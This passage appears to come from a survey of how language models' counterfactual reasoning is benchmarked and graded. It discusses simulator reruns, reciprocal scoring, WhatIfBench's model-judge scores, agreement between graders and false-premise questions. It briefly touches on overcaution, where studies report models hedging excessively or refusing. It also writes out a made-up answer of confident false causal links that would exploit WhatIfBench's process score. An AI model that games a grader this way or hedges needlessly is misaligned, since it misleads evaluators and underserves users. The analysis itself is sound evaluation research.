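Comparing one edited branch with one control can be misleading. A game like Freeciv takes its random numbers in order from a fixed sequence. If an edit leads to one extra battle, that battle uses up a number, and every later event gets a different number from the one it had in the control. A storm on the other side of the world may then strike in one run and miss in the other only because the random numbers shifted.

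Li's team used the placebo branches to measure the problem. In 56% of comparisons, the placebo branch gave exactly the same result as the control. But the average difference between the two was 0.116 on their scale, compared with 0.259 for branches restarted with new random numbers. So part of what counts as the "actual effect" of an edit is luck. They estimate that even someone who knew the true effects would get the direction right only about 71% of the time, because chance differences hide the smaller effects. That makes Claude Opus 5's 65% more impressive than it looks, although the 71% estimate must be rough, since the expert scored 76%.

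Whether a rerun should keep the same chance outcomes depends on the question. Philosophers discuss a case in which someone declines to bet on a coin toss and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that if he had bet on heads, he would have won. They keep the result of the toss because betting would not have affected it. A benchmark that tossed the coin again 1,000 times would give him a 50% chance of winning, which is the right answer to a different question, about how good the bet was before the toss.

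The drug trial that was consistent with two causal models has the same structure. Rerunning the treatment with fresh background factors would give a 50% recovery rate every time and reveal nothing about a particular patient. Learning about that patient requires keeping the patient's own background factors. Pearl's method must infer these by abduction, but a simulator can save them.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CG-World*, turn this into a rule for labelling data. Their dataset consists of short computer-graphics scenes for training models that predict how a scene will develop, and part of it shows containers being handled on a desk. They call an alternative version of a scene a strict counterfactual only if it meets four criteria:

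1. It starts from a course of events that actually occurred in the simulation and was fully recorded.
2. It keeps the outside circumstances, and every mechanism that the change doesn't target, as they were.
3. The simulator actually carries out the alternative.
4. The data record the effect in that individual case, not just an average.

For example, if a container spilled when it was tilted too far, the alternative version might use a smaller tilt but the same liquid, friction and starting position. The result is what would have happened in that scene.

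| Method | Chance events after the change | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 continuations, as in the November version of ForecastBench-Sim | Drawn afresh each time | How probable each outcome is, given the saved state and the change |
| One control and one edited branch, as in CivWorldBench | Start from the same sequence but can drift apart | The effect of the edit, mixed with some luck |
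| A strict counterfactual, as Cai and colleagues define it | Kept as they were, except where the change affects them | What would have happened in that particular run |

The vaccinated epidemics and the edited games in both Freeciv benchmarks fail the first criterion because the model makes its forecast at the moment of the change, without knowing how the unedited world later turned out. These are questions about interventions, even though the researchers can run the simulation with and without the change.

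To make the 500-gold question strictly counterfactual, its writer would have to tell the model how the unedited game ended, then ask how that same game would have ended with the extra gold. The simulator would also need a separate sequence of random numbers for each kind of event, so that an extra battle didn't change the weather. The Sarajevo question is already strictly counterfactual, because anyone answering it knows that war broke out in 1914 and can use that as evidence of how tense Europe already was.

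### Does skill in a simulator carry over to history?

A simulator's reference answers are indisputable only as answers about the simulator. In the standard version of the game Freeciv, several of the civilizations' personality traits had little or no effect, and wars rarely ended. Li's team rewrote parts of the program to change this. The correct answer to "What if this civilization had been more aggressive?" can therefore differ between the two versions, and neither version shows how an aggressive government behaves in the real world.

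Lee's team found that models set the upper end of their forecasts too low in Freeciv. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th-percentile forecast, the number it gives a 25% chance of being exceeded, at most a quarter of the time. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, they did so 55.8% of the time. To see whether the same happened with real events, the team gave 28 models weekly measles case counts from American states between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead, the actual count exceeded the 75th-percentile forecast 82.3% of the time.

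Part of the similarity may come from the choice of cases. The researchers selected large outbreaks and, knowing how each season had gone, started the forecasts before the peak. Even a good forecaster who didn't know how the cases were chosen would often have guessed too low. The measles test also uses ordinary forecasts of what did happen, not counterfactual questions such as how many people would have caught measles if a state had closed its schools.

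Both teams also compared their model rankings with rankings from benchmarks about real events. In the November study, a model's combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with one such benchmark, 0.86 with a second and 0.37 with a third. After the researchers allowed for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero. Li's team report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, each based on four to six models, and conclude that their benchmark measures a specific forecasting ability. But in three of four comparisons, a general capability index they report for the same models matched the real-world results better than their benchmark did. So the agreement may mean only that stronger models do better at most things.

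Those real-world benchmarks can score only answers about events that happened. Researchers use simulators because they lack the correct answers to real counterfactual questions, and they would need those same answers to test directly whether skill at simulated counterfactuals carries over to real ones.

### Taking the answer from a published study

The real world sometimes provides something close to a rerun. In 2008, Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and gave them out by lottery. The losers' outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the winners without the offer of insurance. Economists call such an event a natural experiment when nobody set it up for research. Yanjie He (2026) uses published causal estimates as reference answers to policy questions.

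The Oregon lottery could supply a good question. If the state had not offered the winners Medicaid, would they have visited hospital emergency departments more or less often? The reference answer is "less often", because researchers found that Medicaid increased emergency visits by about 40% over the following 18 months. Many people would say "more often", reasoning that insurance lets patients see a doctor before a problem becomes urgent.

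This answer comes from real people and doesn't depend on a game's code, but it is an average. Some winners may have avoided an emergency because of their insurance, and the study can't identify them. The answer is also specific to one place and time. Research on Massachusetts's 2006 health reform found that wider coverage *reduced* emergency visits, so a question only about "expanding health insurance" would have two published answers.

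A benchmark question may also test recall instead of causal reasoning if the model was trained on the published study. Questions based on new studies avoid this problem for a while. The method covers only changes that somebody has been able to study, usually policies that affected some people or places and not others. It cannot show what would have happened if the archduke had survived in Sarajevo, because there is no comparison group.

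### Scoring forecasters against one another

For questions like that, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring, which needs no outcome. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate, and reward each forecaster for predicting another group's answer. Suppose one group's median estimate is a 30% chance that a European war would have broken out by 1920 if Franz Ferdinand had survived. A member of the other group who said 40% is off by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01.

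The method relies on forecasters having no better way to coordinate than to look for the truth. If I believe the others are competent and also trying to find the right answer, my best guess about their answer is my own best guess about the question. Karger's team tested the method on questions whose answers later became known, and forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. The team then used it to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, where nobody could observe every alternative.

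Reciprocal scoring's success on questions with known answers is encouraging, but it can't show that the method works equally well on questions without them. Forecasters can correct their habits when they regularly learn how ordinary predictions turned out, but they can't learn what would have happened if the assassination in Sarajevo had failed. A mistake that everyone makes on such questions can therefore last indefinitely, and reciprocal scoring rewards people for sharing it. For example, two groups might both answer "Cavaliers" to the LeBron James question because each expects the other to follow the continuation rule. This risk is probably greater if the forecasters are language models trained on much the same text.

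The rule also discourages people from using what only they know. Suppose a historian has found an unpublished letter showing that Vienna had already decided to attack Serbia that summer, whatever happened to the archduke. She has good reason to think a war was much more likely than 30%, but she will get a better score if she ignores the letter, because the other group hasn't seen it.

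## How are long answers graded when no single outcome is correct?

Reciprocal scoring grades a number, but people who ask about Sarajevo usually want an explanation. Historians can agree that one explanation is better argued than another even if they disagree about whether there would have been a war. Political scientists wrote rules for judging such arguments in the 1990s.

### Six criteria for a counterfactual argument

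A widely used list comes from Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Here are its six criteria, applied to the claim that there would have been no general war if Franz Ferdinand had survived:

1. Clarity: state exactly what changes and which outcome is at issue. "No general war" could mean none in 1914 or none for a generation.
2. Logical consistency: the principles that link the premise to the outcome must be compatible with the premise and with one another. This is Goodman's idea of cotenability.
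3. Minimal rewrite: change as few well-established facts as possible. A missed shot in Sarajevo is a small change, but giving Napoleon missiles is not.
4. Consistency with theory: the links should fit generalizations that researchers already accept, for instance about how alliances work in a crisis.
5. Consistency with statistics: the links should also fit known frequencies, such as how often similar crises led to war.
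6. Projectability: the principles should have implications that somebody can test elsewhere. If the argument is that Austria needed a pretext to attack Serbia, governments without a pretext should have held back in other crises.

These criteria apply to the argument, whatever its conclusion. One writer might argue that Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed a war with Serbia, would have gone on restraining Vienna. Another might argue that a later Balkan crisis would have drawn in the same alliances. Both could meet all six criteria and earn high marks.

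A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads, partly because people would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars would have built railroads too. Elster's objection removed one support for Fogel's claim about growth but, as Tetlock and Belkin point out, did not show that the claim was wrong.

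The fourth and fifth criteria are difficult to apply where experts disagree about theory. Tetlock and Belkin themselves were disturbed that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, objects that international relations has no generally accepted theories for an argument to be consistent with. On this point, his own eight criteria only require writers to state which theories and findings they rely on.

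Lebow also wants writers to consider what else the premise would change, whether later events would cancel the effect, and how unlikely a long chain of steps becomes. Suppose a writer claims that if Mozart had lived to 65, he would have founded a new artistic style that kept nationalism in check and so prevented both world wars. If the claim takes five steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. Each consequence a writer adds makes the answer more detailed but less likely to be right as a whole. Lebow believes his criteria can eliminate poor arguments but can't validate the ones that remain.

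### How WhatIfBench scores an answer

Wang and colleagues published WhatIfBench, the benchmark with the question about smartphones, in August 2026. They collected 611 questions from websites including *xkcd What If*, where a cartoonist works out the physics of absurd suggestions; Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, where people test the logic of invented worlds; the AlternateHistory forum; and Quora. Each question needed an explicit premise, enough context, and consequences that take several steps to trace. They accepted 91 questions as they were, revised 129 and rejected 391. Of the 220 they kept, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

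Every answer gets two scores, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does all the grading. The process score is about the links between an answer's claims:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the answer into short claims.
2. It draws arrows between related claims and labels each arrow. Some labels are causal (cause, condition, result, consequence), while others, such as contrast or elaboration, don't count towards the score.
3. For each causal arrow, GPT-5.4 decides whether the text of the answer explicitly supports that link in that direction. The instructions tell it to say no by default.

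process score = (causal links that the text supports) / (all causal links)

If GPT-5.4 finds 20 causal links in an answer and confirms 13, the process score is 65%. An answer with no causal links gets 0.

The rubric score comes from a separate list of criteria for each question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise, explains the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

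rubric score = (sum of the ratings) / (10 × number of criteria)

The final score is the average of the two, taken over all 220 questions. Wang and colleagues tested six models:

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
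| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then. The ranking also depends on the decision to weight the two scores equally, because Qwen3-Max came fourth on process and last on the rubrics. (The six models rank differently again on *IfQA* and CounterBench.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark remains challenging for leading models. GPT-5.5 received a final score of 64.62, with an average rubric rating of about 6.3 out of 10. The final score is not the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Under the grading instructions, a rating of 5 to 6 is "middling", 7 to 8 is good but incomplete, and the judge must choose the lower rating when in doubt. Scores for answers written by historians and engineers would help to show how many of the remaining 35 points are attainable.

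### What the women combat pilots question didn't ask

Wang and colleagues print one full example, the question "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?", with its rubric, a model's answer and the judge's ratings.

The answer predicts a modest military benefit and a much larger effect on American society. It mentions the Women Airforce Service Pilots, who ferried aircraft and trained male pilots, although the military barred them from combat. It suggests missions that women could have flown but argues that these missions would not have changed who won the war. It predicts that women with combat records would have strengthened the campaign for equal rights after 1945.

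| Criterion | Rating | Main reason for the lost points |
|---|---|---|
| A believable historical change that makes the premise possible | 3 | Describes the effects of the policy, not how it came about |
| How the armed forces would have brought women in | 5 | Nothing concrete on recruitment, rank or units |
| Effects on the war | 6 | Little on the number of pilots or the differences between theatres of war |
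| Political and social consequences | 6 | Little on the postwar backlash, jobs or public memory |
| Consistency, uncertainty and comparisons | 5 | No comparison with the Soviet women who flew in combat |

The ratings add up to 25 out of 50, so the rubric score is 50%. The lowest rating is for failing to explain how the United States came to allow women into combat. The question didn't ask for that explanation. It gave the change as a premise and left the consequences open, and the prompt told the model to answer "carefully and directly". Without this criterion, the score would be 22 out of 40, or 55%.

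The criterion probably comes from alternate-history forums, whose members call such a change the "point of divergence" and expect a scenario to have one. Scholars disagree about whether an answer needs one. Lebow would probably support the criterion, because he expects writers to specify the conditions their premise requires.

*Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), a commentary on Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, takes the opposite view. Its example is what the author would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. A missed shopping trip would probably have meant no bread either, but there would still have been bread if the children had finished the oatmeal. The author recommends imagining the kitchen without oatmeal but otherwise unchanged. Looking for the most likely reason the oatmeal is missing answers a different question and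 starts a regress, because that reason would need a reason too. By this standard, the model was right to take the premise as given.

Even graders who want a point of divergence could disagree about what makes a good one. The rubric gives its top rating only to a change rooted in American social history, including different beliefs about gender, and gives a 1 or 2 to an implausible, sudden reversal of policy. Tetlock and Belkin's minimal-rewrite rule favours smaller and later changes, such as a general who was short of pilots in 1942 approving a single experimental squadron.

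A change that begins in the nineteenth century also makes it harder to do well on the fourth criterion. If Americans had long accepted the idea of women in combat, women's service in the war would have changed fewer minds after 1945. Lebow finds the same kind of conflict in the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba if he had won the 1960 election. A president that hawkish might well have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, Cuba would not have been communist and the Soviets would not have put missiles there.

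Wang's team wrote and reviewed the rubrics, so they decided what a good answer must contain. Of the 220 rubrics, 17 needed revision and none was rejected. Such a review can miss criteria that are reasonable in general but don't suit a particular answer. *RAR^2* (2026) had experts apply a sample of criteria from *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, to actual answers. The experts judged about 13% to 15% of the criteria inapplicable. They could drop those criteria, but the judge in WhatIfBench has to rate every criterion, and one that doesn't apply will usually lower the answer's score.

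The simplest fix would be to state the requirement in the question: "Explain how the United States might have come to allow women to fly in combat, and what would have followed." A score of 3 would then be fair for an answer that left out the first part.

### A false chain of causes can score well

The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links, not whether the links are true. Suppose a model answered the question about women pilots like this:

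> Women weigh less than men on average, so American bombers would have used far less fuel. Because they used less fuel, they could have reached Tokyo from California. As a result, Japan would have surrendered in 1942.

This is nonsense, because a pilot's weight makes almost no difference to a bomber weighing more than 20 tonnes. But the text states every link clearly and in the right direction, so a judge that followed the instructions would confirm all three, for a process score of 100%. If the judge then gave the answer 2 out of 10 on every rubric criterion, the answer's final score would be 60%, which is higher than the average for every model in the table except GPT-5.5.

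Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score doesn't measure real-world causal truth. They list plausibility among the things it checks, but the judge's instructions for this score cover only what the text supports. The rubric judge therefore has to catch false claims, and its instructions limit the average rating to 6 if an answer contains a serious factual error. Such an answer could still get a final score of 80% if its links were perfect and its average rating was 6.

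The opposite mistake can also happen when an expert writing for other experts leaves obvious links unstated, because the judge's instructions forbid it to fill them in from general knowledge.

An experiment with prompts suggests that presentation affects scores a good deal. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same questions with CausalCoT, a prompt for step-by-step causal reasoning. Its process score fell from 72.77 to 63.98 on science and technology but rose from 57.38 to 68.32 on history and society. The prompt more likely changed how the model laid out its arguments than how well it reasoned. It may have improved the model's reasoning about history, but it's hard to see why it would have made its reasoning about science so much worse. The result also undermines the researchers' finding that models reason better about science than about society, since GPT-5.5's process score was higher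 on history and society with this prompt.

### Do people and other judges agree with the scores?

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's grades with grades from people. The table gives correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

| | Between people | Between GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Process score | 0.918 | 0.812 |
| Rubric score | 0.921 | 0.875 |
| Final score | 0.937 | 0.833 |

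These are good results for an automatic grader, though people clearly agreed more with one another than with GPT-5.4. The gap is wider when answers are ranked by rubric score, with a rank correlation of 0.888 between people and 0.726 between GPT-5.4 and people.

People also checked the arrows that GPT-5.4 drew between claims and found 89% to 92% of them valid. If GPT-5.4 draws an invalid arrow, one that isn't in the text, and then correctly decides that the text doesn't support it, the answer loses points on the process score for a link it never asserted.

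The researchers ran three more tests:

- They replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, and final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 came first because a model from the same company graded it. The lead of Gemini 3.1 Pro over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from 1.21 points to 0.09, however, so those two are practically tied.
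- They asked GPT-5.5 for longer and shorter answers. Its final score was 65.21 with long answers, 65.58 with short ones and 64.62 with no instruction about length, so padding doesn't seem to help.
- They graded answers that only restated the question. These scored 6.04, close to the minimum of 5 that an answer gets from the lowest possible ratings and no supported links.

The tests show that the grades are fairly reproducible and that a model can't earn many points by saying nothing. But none of the tests included a confident, well-linked and false answer like the one about fuel. Adding a few dozen such answers would show how reliably the rubric judge catches false claims that the process judge ignores.

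The tests also cannot show that the rubrics contain the right criteria, because every grader used the same ones. Two people and two models could all agree that the answer about women pilots has no point of divergence, but their agreement would not show whether it needed one.

A rubric can be wrong even when the judge applies it perfectly. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write a rubric for each programming task and another to grade solutions with it. The paper distinguishes errors in the criteria from errors in the judge's decisions, and it warns against comparing scores from different rubrics because two rubrics for the same task may contain different requirements. A second team could test how much this matters for WhatIfBench by writing its own rubrics for the 220 questions and checking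 whether the models' ranking changes.

Gerek and colleagues could also check their rubric scores against software tests that had already shown which solutions worked, which isn't possible for an answer about women pilots in 1943. When a task had both successful and failed solutions, a successful one outscored a failed one about 83% of the time.

### How well do graders agree on other open-ended answers?

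Rubrics work best when they contain an official answer, which a counterfactual question about Sarajevo doesn't have. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when several model judges graded exam answers with the same rubric, differences between judges accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer.

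Other studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *BLUEX v2* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 between two people, and 0.69 and 0.64 between a model judge and each of them. On legal and financial questions, where good answers vary more, *PRBench* found a kappa of 0.589 between experts. Two of its three model judges did about as well, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605, while the third, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.535. A model judge that matches human agreement on such questions may therefore still often disagree with any particular expert.

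The largest study of this kind, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors had decided whether a model's reply met a written criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much of it.

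Missing context or ambiguous wording in the patient's question multiplied the odds that graders disagreed by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If the same is true of counterfactual questions about history, graders could agree quite well about an answer that leaves the outcome open, and disagree more when a question supposes that Franz Ferdinand survived but doesn't say how. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would not remove most of it.

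The rating scale also affects how well model judges agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, found that agreement was about 20 percentage points higher when each criterion had two levels instead of three. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) also found that a model judge agreed well with experts on two-level grading of short science answers, but less well on finer scales. WhatIfBench uses ten levels. Its overall rubric scores still match people's well, perhaps because averaging over several criteria reduces some of the errors, but the difference between a 5 and a 6 on a single criterion probably means little.

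Some criteria are also harder to grade than others. According to *Autorubric* (2026), graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that required critical analysis, compared with about 15% of those that required a list. Most criteria for the women pilots question require analysis, such as judging whether a historical change is credible.

Clearer criteria may not bring model judges closer to human graders. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when researchers clarified rubrics without consulting human grades, model judges agreed more with one another but not with people. Model judges also err in different directions. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was slightly too lenient, while the judges of research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than the experts. Benchmark makers therefore can't correct for the judge by adjusting scores by a standard amount.

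In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics can identify the better answer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, from intermediate to excellent. Then 51 lawyers either graded the documents with rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two. For each task, the researchers combined the lawyers' judgements into a ranking of the three levels. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for side-by-side choices but only 0.150 for rubrics. When documents of different quality were compared on a single rubric criterion, they got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time.

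The contrast looks smaller for single judgements. Lawyers preferred the better document 66.9% of the time when they compared two directly, and gave it the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The better documents were also usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' success beyond chance in direct comparisons. When GPT-5.4, the judge in WhatIfBench, used the rubrics, the rankings from its scores had an average correlation of only 0.200 with those from the lawyers' rubric scores.

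Historians could compare answers about women combat pilots in the same way, without first agreeing on whether a good answer needs a point of divergence. But their choices would not show what was wrong with the weaker answer, and a historian who thinks the Second World War transformed women's lives might prefer an answer because it supports that view.

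## What does a right or wrong answer show about a model's reasoning?

Even when every grader agrees that an answer is wrong, the mark doesn't show why the model gave it. Suppose a question asks for the highest mountain in a world where Everest has lost 300 metres, and a model answers Everest instead of K2. The model may have subtracted badly, or ignored the premise and recalled the usual fact. It may have rejected the premise because Everest has not lost any height. Or it may have assumed that the same movement of the earth's crust also lowered K2. The answer scores zero in all four cases, though in the last it is arguably not a mistake.

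### When the premise contradicts stored facts

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate the difficulty with a question about Paris. If the city were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To reach their answer, Italy, a model has to drop one stored fact, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris. (As usual, somebody has chosen what to hold fixed. The French built the tower for a world's fair in their capital, and if Paris had always been Italian they might have built it elsewhere.)

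Each prompt in the main experiment contains an instruction to assume that one event causes another, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether some event causes some other event. Guessing would score about 50%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 without extra training.

| How the premise relates to stored knowledge | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
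| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

When Yamin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 160 worked examples, its score on premises that add information rose to about 90%, but its score on premises that contradict stored facts barely improved. On the contradictory premises, the models' answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes followed the stored facts. The researchers conclude that models have trouble overriding stored facts.

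That is probably true, but the cactus question is a poor test of it. The intended chain runs from rain to larger deserts to more cacti, so the expected answer is yes. The premise adds a link from rain to deserts but doesn't remove the direct effect of rain on cacti, whose roots rot in too much water. A model that weighed both effects could reasonably answer no, and the prompt did not let it explain. *WIQA* had the same problem when it multiplied signs along a single path. The researchers also used a language model to generate the chains, prompting it for such things as an event with the opposite of its usual effect. Some of the drop to 50% may therefore come from answers that careful people would dispute, and giving people the same questions would show how much.

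*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) leaves less room for dispute because it tests formal logic. In one example, the premise is that all cats are dogs, and the conclusion is that some cats are dogs. The instructions tell the model to judge only whether the conclusion follows, even if the premises are false. The researchers tested 11 models on six sets of problems, including 1,800 problems of their own. On valid arguments, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

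These averages are rough because, for four of the six sets, the researchers used language models to judge which conclusions conflicted with common knowledge. The gap also varied by argument form. It was small for "if p then q; p; therefore q" but about 32 points for "p or q; not p; therefore q".

Stored knowledge seems to cause the gap. Longer chains of reasoning hardly changed it, so the conflicting problems weren't just more complicated. In another test, the researchers replaced the nouns in syllogisms with random strings, such as "nsjf" for "cat". The models did worse on these than on the believable versions but better than on the unbelievable ones. If unfamiliar content were the whole problem, the random strings should have been the hardest.

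Joishy's team then asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct and, after it had replied, whether the conclusion followed from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points, but putting both requests in one prompt didn't help. On one set of syllogisms, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, so nearly all its earlier mistakes there were on problems whose logic it could handle. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may be smaller today. Still, the result shows that a model can reason well and score low on questions with false premises.

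### Which step goes wrong?

Another way to diagnose a wrong answer is to test each step separately. Yang and colleagues, who printed the question about the unopened treasure chest, did this with 11 existing datasets of text, mathematics, images and code. A model had four tasks:

1. Name the variables in the case: what the question will change, the outcome, anything that connects the two, and the background factors.
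2. Draw the arrows showing which variable affects which.
3. Identify the new value that the premise gives to the changed variable.
4. Infer the connecting variable and the outcome under the new premise.

For each task, the model received the correct results of the earlier ones, so that a mistake in naming the variables couldn't affect later steps. Models mostly scored above 90 out of 100 on drawing the arrows and were generally good at identifying the change. According to the researchers, they had the most trouble naming the variables and inferring the new outcome.

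Their figures suggest that the second difficulty depends heavily on the model. The table compares F1 scores for naming the actual outcome with scores for inferring the outcome under the changed premise.

| Dataset | GPT-5, actual outcome | GPT-5, counterfactual outcome | Llama 4 Scout, actual outcome | Llama 4 Scout, counterfactual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS (everyday situations) | 91.7 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 |
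| Arithmetic in another number base | 85.6 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 52.4 |
| COCO (images with captions) | 73.4 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Open-Critic (writing code) | 70.6 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 39.2 |

Llama 4 Scout scores 24 to 33 points lower when it has to infer an outcome than when it has to name one that occurred, while GPT-5 scores one to four points lower. GPT-5's scores of about 70 on images and code are weak evidence of a problem with counterfactuals, because it scored only slightly higher when describing what happened.

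One possible explanation is that the reference answers in those datasets are hard to match. In one example from the study, a person running a marathon collapses, and the model has to name what connects the running to the collapse. The reference answer is dehydration. Under one prompting method, models answered "overexertion" or "lack of training", which the researchers count as errors because the text doesn't directly support them. But the text doesn't mention dehydration either. Testing each step separately shows where a model departs from the reference answers, but somebody still has to check whether those answers are right.

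### When correcting the premise earns the mark

Counterfactual and false-presupposition questions can be worded almost identically, but they require opposite responses to a false premise. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) takes its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked: if water has to be 100 degrees to become steam, how come you don't get badly burned in saunas? Here "if" means "given that". The user believes the false premise, so the best reply corrects it by explaining that water vapour can exist at many temperatures.

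The best response is the opposite when the grammar makes the question counterfactual, as in "If water had to be 100 degrees to become steam, would saunas burn people?" This user probably knows that the claim is false and wants to know what would follow from it, so a model that only corrects the claim hasn't answered the question.

Graders therefore have to decide what the asker believes. *CREPE* relied on the forum's most upvoted comment. If that comment corrected an assumption in the question, *CREPE* treated the correction as evidence that the asker had made the assumption. Two annotators labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements, but *CREPE* still describes the presence of a presupposition as "inherently debatable".

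The safest reply corrects the assumption and answers the hypothetical: "Steam can be much cooler than that, but if it couldn't, saunas would burn people." A human reader would probably accept this as an answer to either question. An exact-match program would reject it, and the model judge for *SimpleQA Verified* inconsistently graded replies that corrected an assumption.

Models differ widely in how often they reject false presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that, on a set of political questions, a GPT model rejected 84% of them, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. Accepting nearly every presupposition is a serious fault on that test, but it would not lower the Mistral model's score on *IfQA*.

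Training models to challenge false claims might therefore make them worse at hypotheticals. Yamin and colleagues suspect that this has already happened, and that training for factual accuracy encourages models to rely on stored knowledge. They also trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts, with no training for accuracy. After further training on counterfactual questions, these models made the opposite mistake and followed the premise even when it was irrelevant. This contrast is consistent with the researchers' suspicion, but the small models differed from commercial ones in many other ways.

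More recent evidence is indirect. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking for false presuppositions makes models worse at general question answering. In one of its setups, the model receives a list of the question's false presuppositions and instructions to correct them, then answer based on the corrections. If the list included Everest's loss of 300 metres, a model that followed the instructions would restore the mountain's height and answer "Everest".

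Learning to object in one situation may not help a model in another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that a model trained to reject false premises about valid images became more likely to answer questions about invalid images, which it should have declined. The failure rate rose from 0.447 to 0.739. These results concern ordinary questions about images, so they don't establish how such training affects answers to hypotheticals. A direct test would be to train a model on *CREPE*'s corrections and compare its scores on *IfQA* before and after.

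### "It depends", a request for clarification and a refusal

Some replies neither answer the question on its premise nor correct that premise. The table shows how three scoring methods grade possible replies to the question about which team LeBron James would have played for.

| Reply | Exact match with "Cavaliers" | Judge that can choose "not attempted", as for SimpleQA | Rubric with no fixed outcome, as in WhatIfBench |
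|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on which teams would have signed him." | Wrong | Probably not attempted | Some credit for admitting uncertainty, but little for explanation |
| "Do you mean if he had stayed under contract?" | Wrong | Not attempted | Close to the minimum |
| "I can't answer that." | Wrong | Not attempted | Close to the minimum |
| "The Lakers." | Wrong | Incorrect | Low, because it ignores the intended premise |

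Exact match gives all four the same score. The judge separates a false answer from a missing one, but groups a refusal with a useful request for clarification. That request might be the best reply in a conversation, since the premise has at least two reasonable readings. A benchmark that allows only one reply can't show whether the model would have used the clarification well.

Marking "I don't know" as wrong seems fair for the treasure chest, but less fair on a multiple-choice question where a hedge is the only way to express doubt. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on the effects of real policies, with answers that include "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". When researchers told the models to answer as experts in econometrics, 65% of the errors were "no significant change", which the study attributes to excessive hedging. But that answer is a claim about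 what the policy did, so a model that wasn't sure and a model that believed the policy had no effect would give the same answer and lose the same mark.

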